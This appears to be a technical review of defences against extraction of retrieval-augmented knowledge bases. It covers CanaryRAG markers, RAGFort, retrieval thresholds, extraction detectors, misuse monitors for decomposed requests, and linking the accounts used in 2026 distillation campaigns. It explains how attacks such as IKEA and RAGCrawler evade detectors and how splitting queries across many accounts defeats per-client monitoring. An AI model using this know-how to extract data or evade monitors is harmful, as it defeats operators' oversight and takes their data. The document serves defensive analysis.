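CanaryRAG, the defence in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, inserts short random strings such as "f1d" at the start of sentences in the retrieved chunks, just before the chunks enter the prompt. An answer that uses the chunks to solve a customer's problem does not need to contain these markers, but a copy of the chunks usually will. The system releases the answer in short stretches. It searches each stretch together with the previous one, in case a marker is split between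 them, and stops the answer if it finds a marker.

An attacker could tell the model to leave out odd strings or to encode the answer. To catch this, CanaryRAG runs a second language model in parallel. This model receives the client's query, one retrieved chunk with its markers, and an instruction to copy the chunk, so the markers should appear in its output. In the usual setting, the system blocks the answer if two or more markers are missing, because something in the client's query has probably suppressed them.

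The experiments used three assistants with 500 chunks each and allowed up to 1,500 attempts by Pirates of the RAG and RAG-Thief. The attacks recovered 49.6% to 97.4% of the chunks without a defence and 0.2% to 8.8% with CanaryRAG, even though the attacker could continue after each detection. CanaryRAG wrongly flagged at most 0.15% of honest queries and barely changed the quality of answers, but it nearly doubled the computation. It also detected 94.1% of attacks that tried to suppress the markers and 95.6% of those that tried to disguise them. Without the parallel check, these figures fell to 51.8% and 23.4%.

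These are excellent results against verbatim extraction, but the design gives little reason to expect the same against IKEA. A plain question about a genetic disorder produces a paraphrase with no markers in it. The question doesn't interfere with the copying task either, so the markers appear there as expected, and both checks pass. The paper doesn't test benign-query attacks. One attack it did test included instructions to paraphrase, but the parallel check can detect such instructions because they are still commands.

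CanaryRAG still involves some monitoring of clients. It recommends blocking anyone who triggers a set number of flags within a set number of queries, so the operator has to identify each client and keep a history of their flags. If the false positive rate is 0.15% per query and errors are independent, an honest client who asks 300 questions has a 1.1% chance of three or more flags and about a 0.01% chance of five or more.

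### Separating topics and restraining the model

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAGFort* that extractors go deeper into a topic and also use stray passages to find neighbouring topics, so a defence should obstruct both.

To make it harder to move between topics, RAGFort groups the chunks by meaning and trains a new embedding model that places chunks from the same group closer together and different groups further apart. It then rebuilds the index with the new vectors. A question about knee pain should then retrieve fewer passages about arthritis drugs, for example.

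To limit what leaks within a topic, RAGFort has two language models write the answer together. A draft model proposes each token, and the system turns to a reference model when

max q < max p − α D(p, q) + η q(z)/p(z)

Here max q and max p are the draft and reference models' confidence in their preferred next token, and D(p, q) measures how much the two models disagree. The ratio q(z)/p(z) is how much more likely the draft model is than the reference model to reproduce the retrieved chunk z. The weights α and η set how much each term counts. The last term makes the system switch more readily when the draft model is more likely to leak the chunk.

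Across three collections, three language models and two verbatim attacks, RAGFort cut the share of recovered chunks to 0.51 of the undefended level on average. On HealthCareMagic with one of the models, RAG-Thief's recovery fell from 57.2% to 28.0%. Separating the topics alone cut recovery to 0.75 of the undefended level, and restraining the model alone cut it to 0.83. If these effects were independent, combining them would give 0.62, so the two parts worked somewhat better together than expected. Li and colleagues write that accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but their results show a 2.5-point fall on mathematical word problems, from 85.3% to 82.8%.

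The RAGFort experiments did not test benign-query extraction, and their measure could not have shown whether RAGFort helps against it. Like the CanaryRAG experiments, they counted a chunk as recovered only if its word overlap with an answer exceeded 0.5 and its similarity in meaning exceeded 0.85. IKEA's answers average a word overlap of about 0.3 or less, so IKEA would score close to zero even with no defence. Separating the topics might slow IKEA a little by removing stray chunks from its results. But when an attacker asks directly about a topic, the system must still retrieve that topic's chunks, as it would for a customer.

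### Thresholds, summaries and standing instructions

Qi and colleagues included IKEA among the six attacks in their benchmark. The table shows how a minimum similarity score affected four of them. Each figure is the share of retrieved chunks that were new to the attacker, averaged over four collections.

| Attack | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| Random embedding targets | 56.9% | 28.7% |
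| RAG-Thief | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |

On HealthCareMagic, DGEA's gibberish queries typically scored about 0.2 against the chunks they retrieved, while queries from IKEA and RAG-Thief scored about 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 removes much of what DGEA retrieves but leaves most of what IKEA does. Thresholds of 0.5 or 0.7 stopped nearly every attack almost completely, but they also kept the system from finding much of the material that legitimate questions needed.

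The rise in IKEA's figure doesn't necessarily mean that the threshold helped the attack. The figure is the share of retrieved chunks that are new, and the threshold can reduce both the new chunks and the total. Suppose 100 queries retrieve 400 chunks, of which 98 (24.5%) are new. If a threshold discards 150 chunks and 78 of the remaining 250 are new, the share rises to 31.2%, although the attacker has obtained about a fifth fewer new chunks. In separate tests on two medical collections, the threshold lowered IKEA's share slightly, from 15.8% to 13.7% in Chinese and from 24.2% to 22.2% in Vietnamese.

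Telling the model to summarise the retrieved text had a much larger effect on copying. On the Vietnamese collection, it cut word overlap from 100% to 4.2% for a crude attack made of random tokens. IKEA copied almost nothing to begin with, so its overlap fell only from 2.0% to 0.1%, and the share of new chunks it retrieved hardly changed (24.2% to 23.5%). A standing instruction not to reveal raw or private text also reduced what most attacks obtained. Qi and colleagues single out IKEA as the exception, because the model rarely refuses its questions.

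Summarising could still hinder benign-query extraction in a way that word overlap doesn't measure. Suppose a support ticket contains ten facts, and a talkative assistant mentions four of them when asked for one. If the assistant gives only the fact requested, an attacker may need up to four times as many questions to extract all ten. A customer who wanted only the restart command loses nothing, but one who didn't know to ask about backups would miss a warning about them. In the CanaryRAG experiments, summarising reduced the quality of a medical assistant's answers, lowering their similarity to reference answers from 0.517 to 0.485, and cut recovery by the Pirates of the RAG attack only from 97.4% to 76.0%.

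Operators can also rewrite the whole collection in advance, so the original wording is never available to copy. Qi and colleagues found that one such method, SAGE, reduced the similarity between answers and retrieved text more than summaries or standing instructions did. They consider it too expensive for large collections, estimating $217.50 for HealthCareMagic and about $6,100 for the 517,000 Enron emails, with more than ten days of processing for each. The money seems a minor obstacle for a firm that spent far more building its archive, but the delay would matter more if the archive changed every week. A more basic limitation is that SAGE preserves the documents' meaning, which is what a benign-query extractor collects.

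### Swapping in unrelated documents

Wang and colleagues tried to disrupt IKEA at the retrieval stage by replacing a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the documents retrieved for each query with documents from the 100 least relevant to that query. The table compares IKEA's extraction efficiency with the service's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Share replaced | HealthCareMagic: efficiency / accuracy | Harry Potter: efficiency / accuracy | Pokémon: efficiency / accuracy |
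|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 / 0.34 | 0.67 / 0.91 | 0.61 / 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.12 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.64 | 0.13 / 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.17 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.56 | 0.12 / 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.30 / 0.03 | 0.29 / 0.61 | 0.22 / 0.00 |

On Pokémon, the smallest swap made the attack about five times less efficient, but it also made the service useless. Part of the damage to IKEA came from bad answers, which led it to choose worse keywords for its next queries. The share of its queries that got a real answer fell from 69% to 46%. For the queries that did get one, the share of retrieved documents that were new fell from about 88% to 28%.

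The damage to the service, an accuracy of 0.00, is much harder to explain. A tenth of four documents is less than one, so suppose the system replaced one in four. If the answer to each question is in a single document, that document will remain three times in four, and accuracy should be about 0.75. Even a model with no documents seems able to score well above zero. In another experiment, substitutes built from attacks that had extracted nothing still answered 17% of Pokémon questions correctly, though the comparison is rough because the paper's accuracy figures don't all agree with one another.

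The results for Harry Potter are also strange. After the 10% swap, the system still gave real answers to 72% of IKEA's questions, but the similarity of its answers to the retrieved documents fell from 0.79 to 0.10. That is lower than the 0.64 measured when the same language model answered IKEA's questions with no documents. On all three collections, IKEA was also more efficient with half the documents replaced than with a tenth, although larger swaps should have done more harm.

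These figures suggest that the system received mostly unrelated text, or that the model stopped answering normally as soon as its input contained any. Either would explain why the size of the swap mattered so little, and either would make the experiment poor evidence of what replacing one document in ten would do elsewhere. An operator tempted by the fall in efficiency should first measure the effect on its own customers' questions.

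### Randomising what the system retrieves

A gentler intervention is to randomize retrieval. The system draws a similarity cut-off at random and passes the documents above it to the language model, instead of always passing the best K. Wang and colleagues tested this form of differential privacy with an ε of 0.5. The randomness affects only which documents the model receives. The model still receives those documents in full, so the ε does not limit what an answer reveals about them.

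| Collection | IKEA's efficiency before | After | Fewer documents returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCareMagic | 0.93 | 0.55 | 21% |
| Harry Potter | 0.85 | 0.75 | 19% |
| Pokémon | 0.75 | 0.55 | 10% |

IKEA would need about 1.7 times as many queries to collect the same number of documents on HealthCareMagic, at least early in the attack, but only 1.13 times as many on Harry Potter.

Much of this protection may come from returning less. On HealthCareMagic, the share of IKEA's queries that got a real answer also fell, from 99% to 84%. If the efficiency score still divides by the original K, 21% fewer documents and this drop in answers would together lower it from 0.93 to about 0.62. Only the remaining fall to 0.55 would need another explanation, such as the randomness disrupting IKEA's choice of keywords. On Harry Potter, efficiency fell by 12%, a smaller drop than in the number of documents.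 An operator might therefore get a similar benefit by lowering K, which is easier to explain to customers and returns the same documents when a question is repeated.

Wang and colleagues did not measure how the random cut-off affected answer accuracy. They expect some loss, because the system omits lower-ranked documents that may still be relevant.

### Who bears the cost

These defences affect every client on every query, whereas a monitor that leads to suspensions affects only the clients it flags. Suppose a service has 1,000 honest clients who each ask 100 questions a month. A defence that lowers accuracy by two percentage points makes 2,000 more of the 100,000 answers wrong, or about two per client. A monitor with a false positive rate of 1% suspends ten honest clients, who lose up to 1,000 answers between them. The monitor does less damage in total but concentrates it on ten clients,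 who may well leave. Changing the answers also limits extractors whom the monitor would miss.

An operator could combine the two approaches by changing answers only for suspected clients. If a defence costs an honest client c points of accuracy and reduces an extractor's yield by a share r, then applying it only to flagged clients gives

average honest loss = false positive rate × c

average reduction in extraction = true positive rate × r

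Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by two points and halves what an extractor obtains, and a detector flags 60% of extractors and 5% of honest clients. Applying the defence only to flagged clients reduces extraction by 30% on average instead of 50%, but the average accuracy loss for honest clients drops from two points to 0.1. Any detector better than guessing gives more protection per point of accuracy lost than applying the defence to everyone, although the extractors it misses keep their full yield.

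The detector can therefore be weaker than one that triggers suspensions, but only if the change to the answers is mild. If one client in 1,000 is an extractor, the detector in this example flags an average of about 50 honest clients and 0.6 extractors per 1,000 clients, so roughly 99% of the clients who get altered answers are honest. Most of them could tolerate shorter summaries or a smaller K. Swapping in unrelated documents would be indefensible, because it could give honest clients wrong answers without warning, which could be dangerous in a medical service.

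The detector also has to act early. RAGCrawler can extract half of a small collection in about 200 queries, so changing the answers after that would protect only the rest. A defence that changes answers only for suspicious clients also has to identify each client and track its query history again. An attacker with two accounts could ask both the same question, notice when one starts to get less detailed answers, and continue from a new account.

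## Can slow extraction be told from honest heavy use?

To suspend suspected clients or reduce only their answers, an operator needs a detector that can identify them. In one published experiment, Wang and colleagues built two such detectors and tested them against IKEA, their own benign-query extraction attack. Both detectors largely failed, but the experiment left out the most promising signals and probably heavy users too.

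### Two detectors against IKEA

Seq-Detect is a transformer that Wang and colleagues trained to recognise abnormal sequences, using data from three attacks and from conversations between humans and RAG systems. Sem-Detect, which is based on ControlNet, monitors the model's activations for semantic drift.

The table shows how much extraction each detector caught at two false positive rates.

| Attack | Detector | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 10% false positives |
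|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | Seq-Detect | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| DGEA | Sem-Detect | 1.00 | 100% | 99% |
| RAG-Thief | Seq-Detect | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| RAG-Thief | Sem-Detect | 0.99 | 97% | 99% |
| IKEA | Seq-Detect | 0.76 | 3% | 24% |
| IKEA | Sem-Detect | 0.75 | 0% | 11% |

The near-perfect results on DGEA and RAG-Thief add little protection, because simple input checks already stop both attacks.

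The AUCs for IKEA overstate how well the detectors work. At a 10% false positive rate, Sem-Detect caught 11% of IKEA, barely more than random flagging would. Seq-Detect caught 24%, and only 3% at a 1% false positive rate. Its AUC of 0.76 would correspond to about 39% and 9% if suspicion scores for honest use and for IKEA followed bell curves of equal width. Some honest traffic must therefore have scored as more suspicious than most of IKEA's, so a strict threshold flags that honest traffic first.

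### From detection rates to alarms

Suppose a service has 10,000 clients, 10 of whom are extracting, and the detector makes one decision per client. The last two rows of the table are for an attack that the detector always catches.

| Detector and attack | False positive rate | Honest clients flagged | Extractors flagged | Extractors as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Detect, IKEA | 10% | 999 | 2.4 | 0.24% |
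| Seq-Detect, IKEA | 1% | 100 | 0.3 | 0.30% |
| Sem-Detect, IKEA | 10% | 999 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| Sem-Detect, IKEA | 1% | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Attack always caught | 10% | 999 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Attack always caught | 1% | 100 | 10 | 9.1% |

If staff spend 15 minutes reviewing each client that Seq-Detect flags at the 10% setting, they will work for about 250 hours and come across 2.4 extractors. They must also recognise those extractors, which may be no easier for a person than for the detector.

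At a 1% false positive rate, ten of every eleven clients the detector flags are honest, even if it catches every extractor. To fix this, the false positive rate has to fall to roughly the share of clients who are extracting. For half of the flagged clients to be extractors, the rate would have to be 0.1% for an attack the detector always catches, and about 0.024% for one it catches 24% of the time. A rate of 0.024% is one false alarm per 4,200 honest clients, so an operator would need many thousands of honest histories to measure it.

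The figure of 10 extractors is invented, and few operators will know the real number. The ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate doesn't depend on it, and this ratio is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a client is extracting. At the 10% setting, the factor is 2.4 for Seq-Detect and 1.1 for Sem-Detect. Even if one client in ten were extracting, only 21% of the clients that Seq-Detect flagged would be extractors.

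It is also generous to assume that the operator makes only one decision per client. An operator who repeats the check every month at a 1% false positive rate would flag between 1% of honest clients (if the same clients trigger the alarm every time) and 11% (if each month's errors are independent) at least once in a year. Repeated flags on the same clients seem more likely, since a heavy user this month will probably be one next month.

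### Weaknesses in the experiment

Wang and colleagues set out to show that IKEA is hard to detect, so they had little incentive to keep improving the detectors, as is common in papers that introduce attacks. The 24% figure is therefore better read as the result of a first attempt than as a limit on what detectors can do.

Wang and colleagues also don't name the three attacks in Seq-Detect's training data or describe how they divided the data between training and testing. The attacks could be the three in the results table, which include IKEA, or the three older ones used as comparisons elsewhere in the paper (RAG-Thief, DGEA and Pirates of the RAG). If Seq-Detect was trained on IKEA and still caught only 24% of it, IKEA's queries must be hard to distinguish from honest ones, at least with the information the detector had. If it was trained only on the older attacks, it learned to recognise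 commands and gibberish, so its failure on IKEA is unsurprising, and an operator who trained a detector on IKEA's queries might do much better.

For the human conversations, Wang and colleagues cite *DialogueForge* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a framework in which language models play the human user, starting from opening prompts that real people sent to chatbots. If they used its output unchanged, the test's examples of honest use were general conversations with simulated users.

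Simulated users could bias the result in either direction. GPT-4o wrote IKEA's questions, so language models would have written both the attack questions and the honest ones. A detector would then have fewer differences in style to use than if real customers, with their typing errors and half-finished questions, had written the honest ones. But the difference in topic between general conversation and a medical knowledge base might have made detection easier.

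A false positive rate measured on simulated users may well not hold for real ones. *Real or Robotic?* (2024) took real conversations with a chatbot, gave language models the first message and its reply, and had them write the person's next message. Across 100,000 pairs of dialogues and 21 measures of style, vocabulary, grammar and meaning, the simulated messages matched the real ones relatively poorly.

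The simulated users probably include no heavy users. Zhu and colleagues report that all the models they tried had trouble keeping long conversations coherent and natural, so their simulated users are unlikely to have asked hundreds of questions each. IKEA's main experiments ran for 256 questions. The false positive rates in the first table therefore probably apply to ordinary conversations, and trainees and shared helpdesk accounts could well trigger more alarms than the average simulated user.

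Wang and colleagues don't state how many queries Seq-Detect examined at a time, or whether it received their text, their embeddings or something else. Both example IKEA queries they print end with "Better give me some examples", and they instruct the question-writing model to write very general questions. If most IKEA queries end the same way, a detector trained on IKEA and given the text should have caught them easily. Seq-Detect's low score suggests that it either didn't receive the text or wasn't trained on IKEA, though two examples are weak evidence. An operator shouldn't rely on the phrase, because an attacker can delete it.

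Sem-Detect caught all of the DGEA attacks at a 1% false positive rate but only 99% at 10%. These figures are inconsistent, because loosening a threshold can't reduce the number of attacks caught, but the difference is tiny and might come from separate runs. A bigger problem is that Wang and colleagues give no sample sizes, so we can't calculate margins of error for the 3% and the 24%. If they tested 100 honest sequences, for example, a single sequence would have determined the 1% threshold.

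### Longer histories and chunk counts

The experiment is reasonable evidence against relying on these two detectors, as built, to stop IKEA, but much weaker evidence against detectors that accumulate more history.

Wang and colleagues describe both detectors as finding suspicious queries, and ControlNet scores each query separately. Sem-Detect's figures may well be rates per query too, in which case the alarm table above doesn't apply to it. An AUC of 0.75 means that at some threshold, looser than those in the table, the detector flags IKEA at least 29 percentage points more often than honest use. Over 256 queries, that would be at least 75 extra flags. If queries were independent, chance would typically change a client's total by no more than about 8, so counting flags would separate IKEA from honest clients almost completely.

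Real clients would be harder to tell apart, because a customer with an unusual speciality would keep triggering flags for the same reason and accumulate them as quickly as an extractor. The calculation shows only that weak scores for single queries can combine into a strong score for a long history. The strength of that combined score depends on how much honest clients differ, which the experiment didn't measure.

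Counting chunks is the other obvious omission. Wang and colleagues compared IKEA with several simpler ways of generating harmless-looking questions, and their results roughly indicate what a chunk counter would record. One method asks a language model to continue from the last answer, much as a curious customer might. Its extraction efficiency was 0.27, compared with 0.88 for IKEA under the same conditions. The best of the simpler methods, which uses all the answers so far to write the next question, reached 0.51. At four chunks per query, 256 queries would yield about 280 different chunks with the first method, 520 with the second and 900 with IKEA.

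An operator could distinguish honest heavy users from IKEA by counting chunks if those users resemble the method that follows up its last answer. That resemblance is uncertain because the method is also an attack, and a language model wrote its questions. The operator's own count would also be somewhat higher, because efficiency excludes declined questions. To compare IKEA with real users instead, an operator can count the distinct chunks that its existing heavy users retrieve, which requires no examples of attacks.

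As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the experiment and no published test of any query-set detector against RAGCrawler, although the literature is scattered enough that one could have been missed. Yao and colleagues tested RAGCrawler against the built-in safeguards of GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model. RAG-Thief recovered nothing from that model, while RAGCrawler covered 46.5% to 79.9% of each collection. None of the defences they tested takes a client's earlier questions into account.

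*RAGLeak* (October 2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in RAG systems, tests its attack against three detectors that it treats as representative. One measures the similarity between answers and the knowledge base, another screens inputs with a second language model, and the third is CanaryRAG. As the paper describes them, none uses a client's history.

### Monitors that look for a harmful whole

Research on the misuse of AI agents provides better evidence that history helps. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested whether a monitor could detect these attacks. The test used 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences of requests from DecomposedHarm, a 2025 dataset. The harmful sequences contain 3 to 13 requests, with a median of 7. A language model played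 both the agent carrying out the requests and the agent's tools.

In one of their examples, the agent drafts an email that imitates a trusted sender, sends it, collects the passwords that come back, logs in with them and emails the stolen data to the attacker. The monitor, another language model, rates how suspicious the conversation is from 1 to 10 after each new message. The table shows three versions of the monitor, with the threshold set so that each flags at most 10% of harmless sequences.

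| What the monitor uses | AUC | Harmful sequences caught |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.904 | 78.4% |
| The whole conversation so far | 0.960 | 95.6% |
| Passages extracted from the conversation so far | 0.953 | 93.2% |

Giving the monitor access to the whole conversation cut the share of missed attacks from 21.6% to 4.4%, which is direct evidence that a monitor can detect a pattern spread over several requests. But in the hypothetical service with 10,000 clients, a monitor with that miss rate and a 10% false-positive rate would flag 999 honest clients along with 9.6 attackers.

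In another 2026 experiment, described by Pramod and colleagues, an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more history missed it, and only one that kept a running record of suspicious developments caught it. This favours detectors that add up evidence, such as CUSUM, over those that reread a long transcript from scratch.

The results transfer only partly to extraction, because the requests in a decomposition attack are harmful when combined. Pramod and colleagues define such an attack as a set of requests that together achieve a forbidden goal, although no single request does. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) builds a similar benchmark by splitting each of 253 harmful tasks into about six pieces. Three safety classifiers then check that each piece looks harmless on its own. A monitor that reassembles the pieces recovers the harmful task.

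If a monitor analyzes 300 of RAGCrawler's questions together, it finds a client who wants to know a lot about the product. The service exists to answer such questions, and nothing in their combined meaning is forbidden. The harm lies in how much the client takes and what they do with it afterwards. The operator can measure the amount taken but can't see its later use from the conversation.

An agent's messages also reveal more than questions do. In the test by Pramod and colleagues, the agent's current message alone was enough to catch 78.4% of harmful sequences, probably because an agent has to state what it is about to do. The intent detector that examined RAGCrawler's queries one at a time caught only about 1% of them. The two figures come from different tests and can't be compared closely, but a monitor for extraction clearly gets far less evidence from each message.

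A monitor that rereads a client's full history after each request is practical for 13 requests, but slow extraction involves hundreds. If each question and its answer total 300 tokens, rereading the history after each of 256 queries means processing about 9.9 million tokens for one client. Reading the finished history once takes only 77,000, so an operator would do better to run such a monitor once a week.

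Pramod and colleagues caution that good performance on their benchmark is not evidence that the monitor is robust to an attacker who deliberately evades it. They also chose their thresholds on the same harmless sequences they used to measure false positives, so the thresholds were suited to the test data.

An operator could still adapt the method by asking the monitor a different question, such as whether the client seems to have a problem to solve or is working through the collection subject by subject. A language model might detect that a client has requested the fix for every known fault without describing one of their own. But a trainee's requests would probably look the same. Nobody appears to have tested such a monitor on RAG extraction.

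### How much an extractor can take while looking honest

A trainee and a thief could send exactly the same questions, and no detector that relies on those questions could then tell them apart. The limit for less perfect imitations is

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ δ

Here δ is the total variation distance between honest and extracting histories, which is the most that the probability of any set of histories can differ between the two groups. It is 0 when extractors behave exactly like honest clients and 1 when the two groups never produce the same history. If an attacker reduces δ to 0.05, any detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 6% of such attacks.

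But an attacker who imitates an honest heavy user in every respect has to extract slowly, because they can retrieve no more new chunks than that user would. Suppose only 1% of honest clients of the 10,000-chunk support service retrieve more than 400 new chunks in a month. An extractor who stays within that limit needs at least 17.5 months to cover 70% of the collection. If they go faster, the operator can find them among the clients who exceed 400, with far fewer honest clients to review.

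The answer therefore depends on the service. On the support service, an extractor who wants the whole archive within a few weeks should stand out by how many chunks they retrieve, even if every question looks natural. Wide reading is more common on a research tool. If 1% of its users retrieve more than 3,000 new chunks a month from a collection the same size as the support archive, an extractor can cover 70% of the collection in under two and a half months and still look like an ordinary heavy user.

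These times are for a single client. Ten linked accounts would cut the 17.5 months to less than two.

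## Can queries be tied to one actor?

Rate limits, query-set detectors and drift monitors keep a separate record for each client, so an actor who opens a second account gets a new, empty record. Using many false identities in this way is a Sybil attack. If m linked accounts split the queries equally, each record contains only 1/m of them, and the attack takes 1/m of the time.

The 10,000-chunk support service returns four chunks per query, so an attacker needs at least 1,750 queries to cover 70% of the collection. The service has a cap of 100 queries a day. The table shows the minimum of 1,750 queries divided among linked accounts.

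| Linked accounts | Time under the cap | Queries per account | Coverage per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 days | 1,750 | 70% |
| 5 | 3.5 days | 350 | 14% |
| 20 | Under a day | 88 | 3.5% |
| 100 | Under a day | 18 | 0.7% |

With 20 accounts, no account needs a full day's allowance, so the cap causes no delay. A distinct-chunk budget works little better. If each account may retrieve 500 chunks, 14 accounts can cover 70% of the collection and 20 can cover all of it, provided no two accounts retrieve the same chunk.

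Splitting queries across accounts is less effective against detectors that need few queries. The sequential test described earlier needed about 25 queries to flag an extractor when half of honest users' queries were novel, so it would catch most of the 20 accounts long before their 88th query. If 70% of honest queries were novel, it would need about 111, and most accounts would finish before being flagged. The attacker can also give each account its own subjects, so that each looks like a specialist. This defeats measures of how widely a client's queries range across topics, although each account's novelty rate stays high.

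Splitting the work across 20 accounts does carry a risk for the attacker. If each account has a 10% chance of triggering an alarm, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Tracing that account to the other 19 would let the operator stop the whole attack instead of a twentieth of it.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

No public report appears to describe RAG extraction through linked accounts. The best field evidence is about distillation, in which a developer trains one language model on another's answers. Like RAG extraction, distillation requires many answers from a service that the developer can only query.

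In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average across all the accounts is about 670 exchanges each. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the activity lasted weeks to months. Over 30 days, each account would average about 22 exchanges a day, which many honest customers would exceed.

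Anthropic identified each laboratory from different evidence. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which hid the connection between them for longer, but its request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax from request metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

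The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The prompts included an instruction about which language to reason in. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time, but doesn't say how many accounts were involved or how it connected the prompts. The case is therefore evidence that an operator can recognise a campaign, but not that it can link accounts.

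More detail emerged in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further campaigns, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the numbers of accounts and exchanges. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a July campaign against the company's own models, and The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives the figures. The number of requests per account shows how differently the attackers spread their work.

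| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against OpenAI, 24–25 July | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 days | 2 |
| Moonshot, against Claude | 5,380 | About 300,000 | 10 days | 6 |
| Zhipu, against Claude | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | 282 |
| Alibaba, against Claude, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 860 |

A cap of 100 queries a day per account would have forced Alibaba to run about 30,000 accounts at its peak, but it would not have affected the average account in the Moonshot campaign or the campaign against OpenAI. Accounts in the latter made about four extraction requests each over the two days, so a detector that studies one client at a time would have almost no data.

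OpenAI found the accounts through the wording of their prompts. Related patterns led it to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it had fully disrupted by 28 July. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the Alibaba accounts to a single effort because they all used one fixed prompt.

RAG extractors would probably be harder to link. RAGCrawler discards questions that resemble earlier ones, so its accounts need not share any wording. They also need fewer accounts. An attacker who needs only 20 can set up each one by hand, with its own card and internet connection, whereas anyone running thousands has to automate sign-up, payment and network connections, which leaves traces that the accounts share.

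The companies could also report only the campaigns they had detected, so their reports don't show how many they missed. Their claims about who was responsible have some outside support. Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI also blame DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Zhipu for distilling American models. The public evidence is weaker for the July campaign against OpenAI. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for blaming people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot had denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says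 actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI was also unsure whether a single actor ran all the accounts. An operator can enforce a joint limit without settling this, as long as it knows the accounts act together.

Banning the accounts seems to help only temporarily. Anthropic found that the resellers who supply them replace each one it bans. Moonshot had hundreds of accounts in the February disclosure and later used 5,380 in ten days. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that by November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week.

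### Signals that link accounts

Operators can check payment details and identity at sign-up. Two accounts with the same bank card or company registration number probably have the same owner, and requiring a new card or registration for each account makes extra identities harder to obtain. Attackers look for the easiest way to get an account. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudulent accounts most often came through those routes.

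Network and device signals include the IP address, the browser or software version and other technical details sent with each request. Resellers can remove much of this information. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that some intermediaries automatically hide information about their users, and that distillers automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one. The agencies recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. This comparison may be less useful for a private knowledge base, which is often available through only one service.

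An operator can compare timing by counting the hours in which two accounts are both active. Suppose each is active in 20 of a month's 720 hours. If they are unrelated and equally likely to be active at any hour, they will share about 0.6 hours (20 × 20 / 720), so sharing 15 would be strong evidence of a link. But if they belong to unrelated office workers who are active only during the same 176 working hours, the expected overlap is 2.3 hours. Attackers can avoid overlap by using their accounts one at a time. The operator could then look for handovers, such as a new account that appears just after a ban and continues with the next subject.

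Even a very accurate signal produces many false links, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients. A service with 10,000 clients has about 50 million pairs. If a signal wrongly links one honest pair in 100,000, it produces about 500 false links, while 20 accounts belonging to one attacker produce only 190 true ones. Also requiring a match on a second signal, which wrongly links one pair in 1,000, would reduce the 500 false links to about 0.5 if the two signals' errors were independent. However, the errors are often correlated. Colleagues, for example, share a payment card, a network and working hours because they work for the same firm.

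### Pooling what the accounts retrieved

Once the operator has linked some accounts, it can merge their logs and treat them as one client. If Rᵢ is the set of chunks retrieved for account i, then

joint coverage = |R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ R_m| / N

The 20 accounts in the first table each cover 3.5% of the chunks and have none in common, so together they cover 70%. Twenty accounts that each retrieved 350 chunks at random would together cover 1 − (1 − 0.035)²⁰, or 51%. Honest customers should usually cover less than that, because they keep asking about the same common faults. Merging the logs also gives the operator the full history of 1,750 queries to run through any of the detectors described earlier.

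Pooling accounts' retrievals is best for deciding which groups deserve attention after payment, network or timing evidence has linked them. Without that evidence, a detector would have to search all accounts for groups whose retrievals overlap little and together cover much of the collection. It couldn't check every group, because 10,000 clients form about 4 × 10⁶¹ different groups of 20. A more efficient search would still find innocent groups, since 20 customers who each use a different product can produce the same pattern.

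Honest colleagues can still look exactly like an attacker. Suppose a customer is moving to a new version of the software and divides the manual among 20 engineers. They share an employer, a payment card and a network, work at the same times, and each read a different part. The operator could correctly link them and still be wrong to accuse them of extraction.

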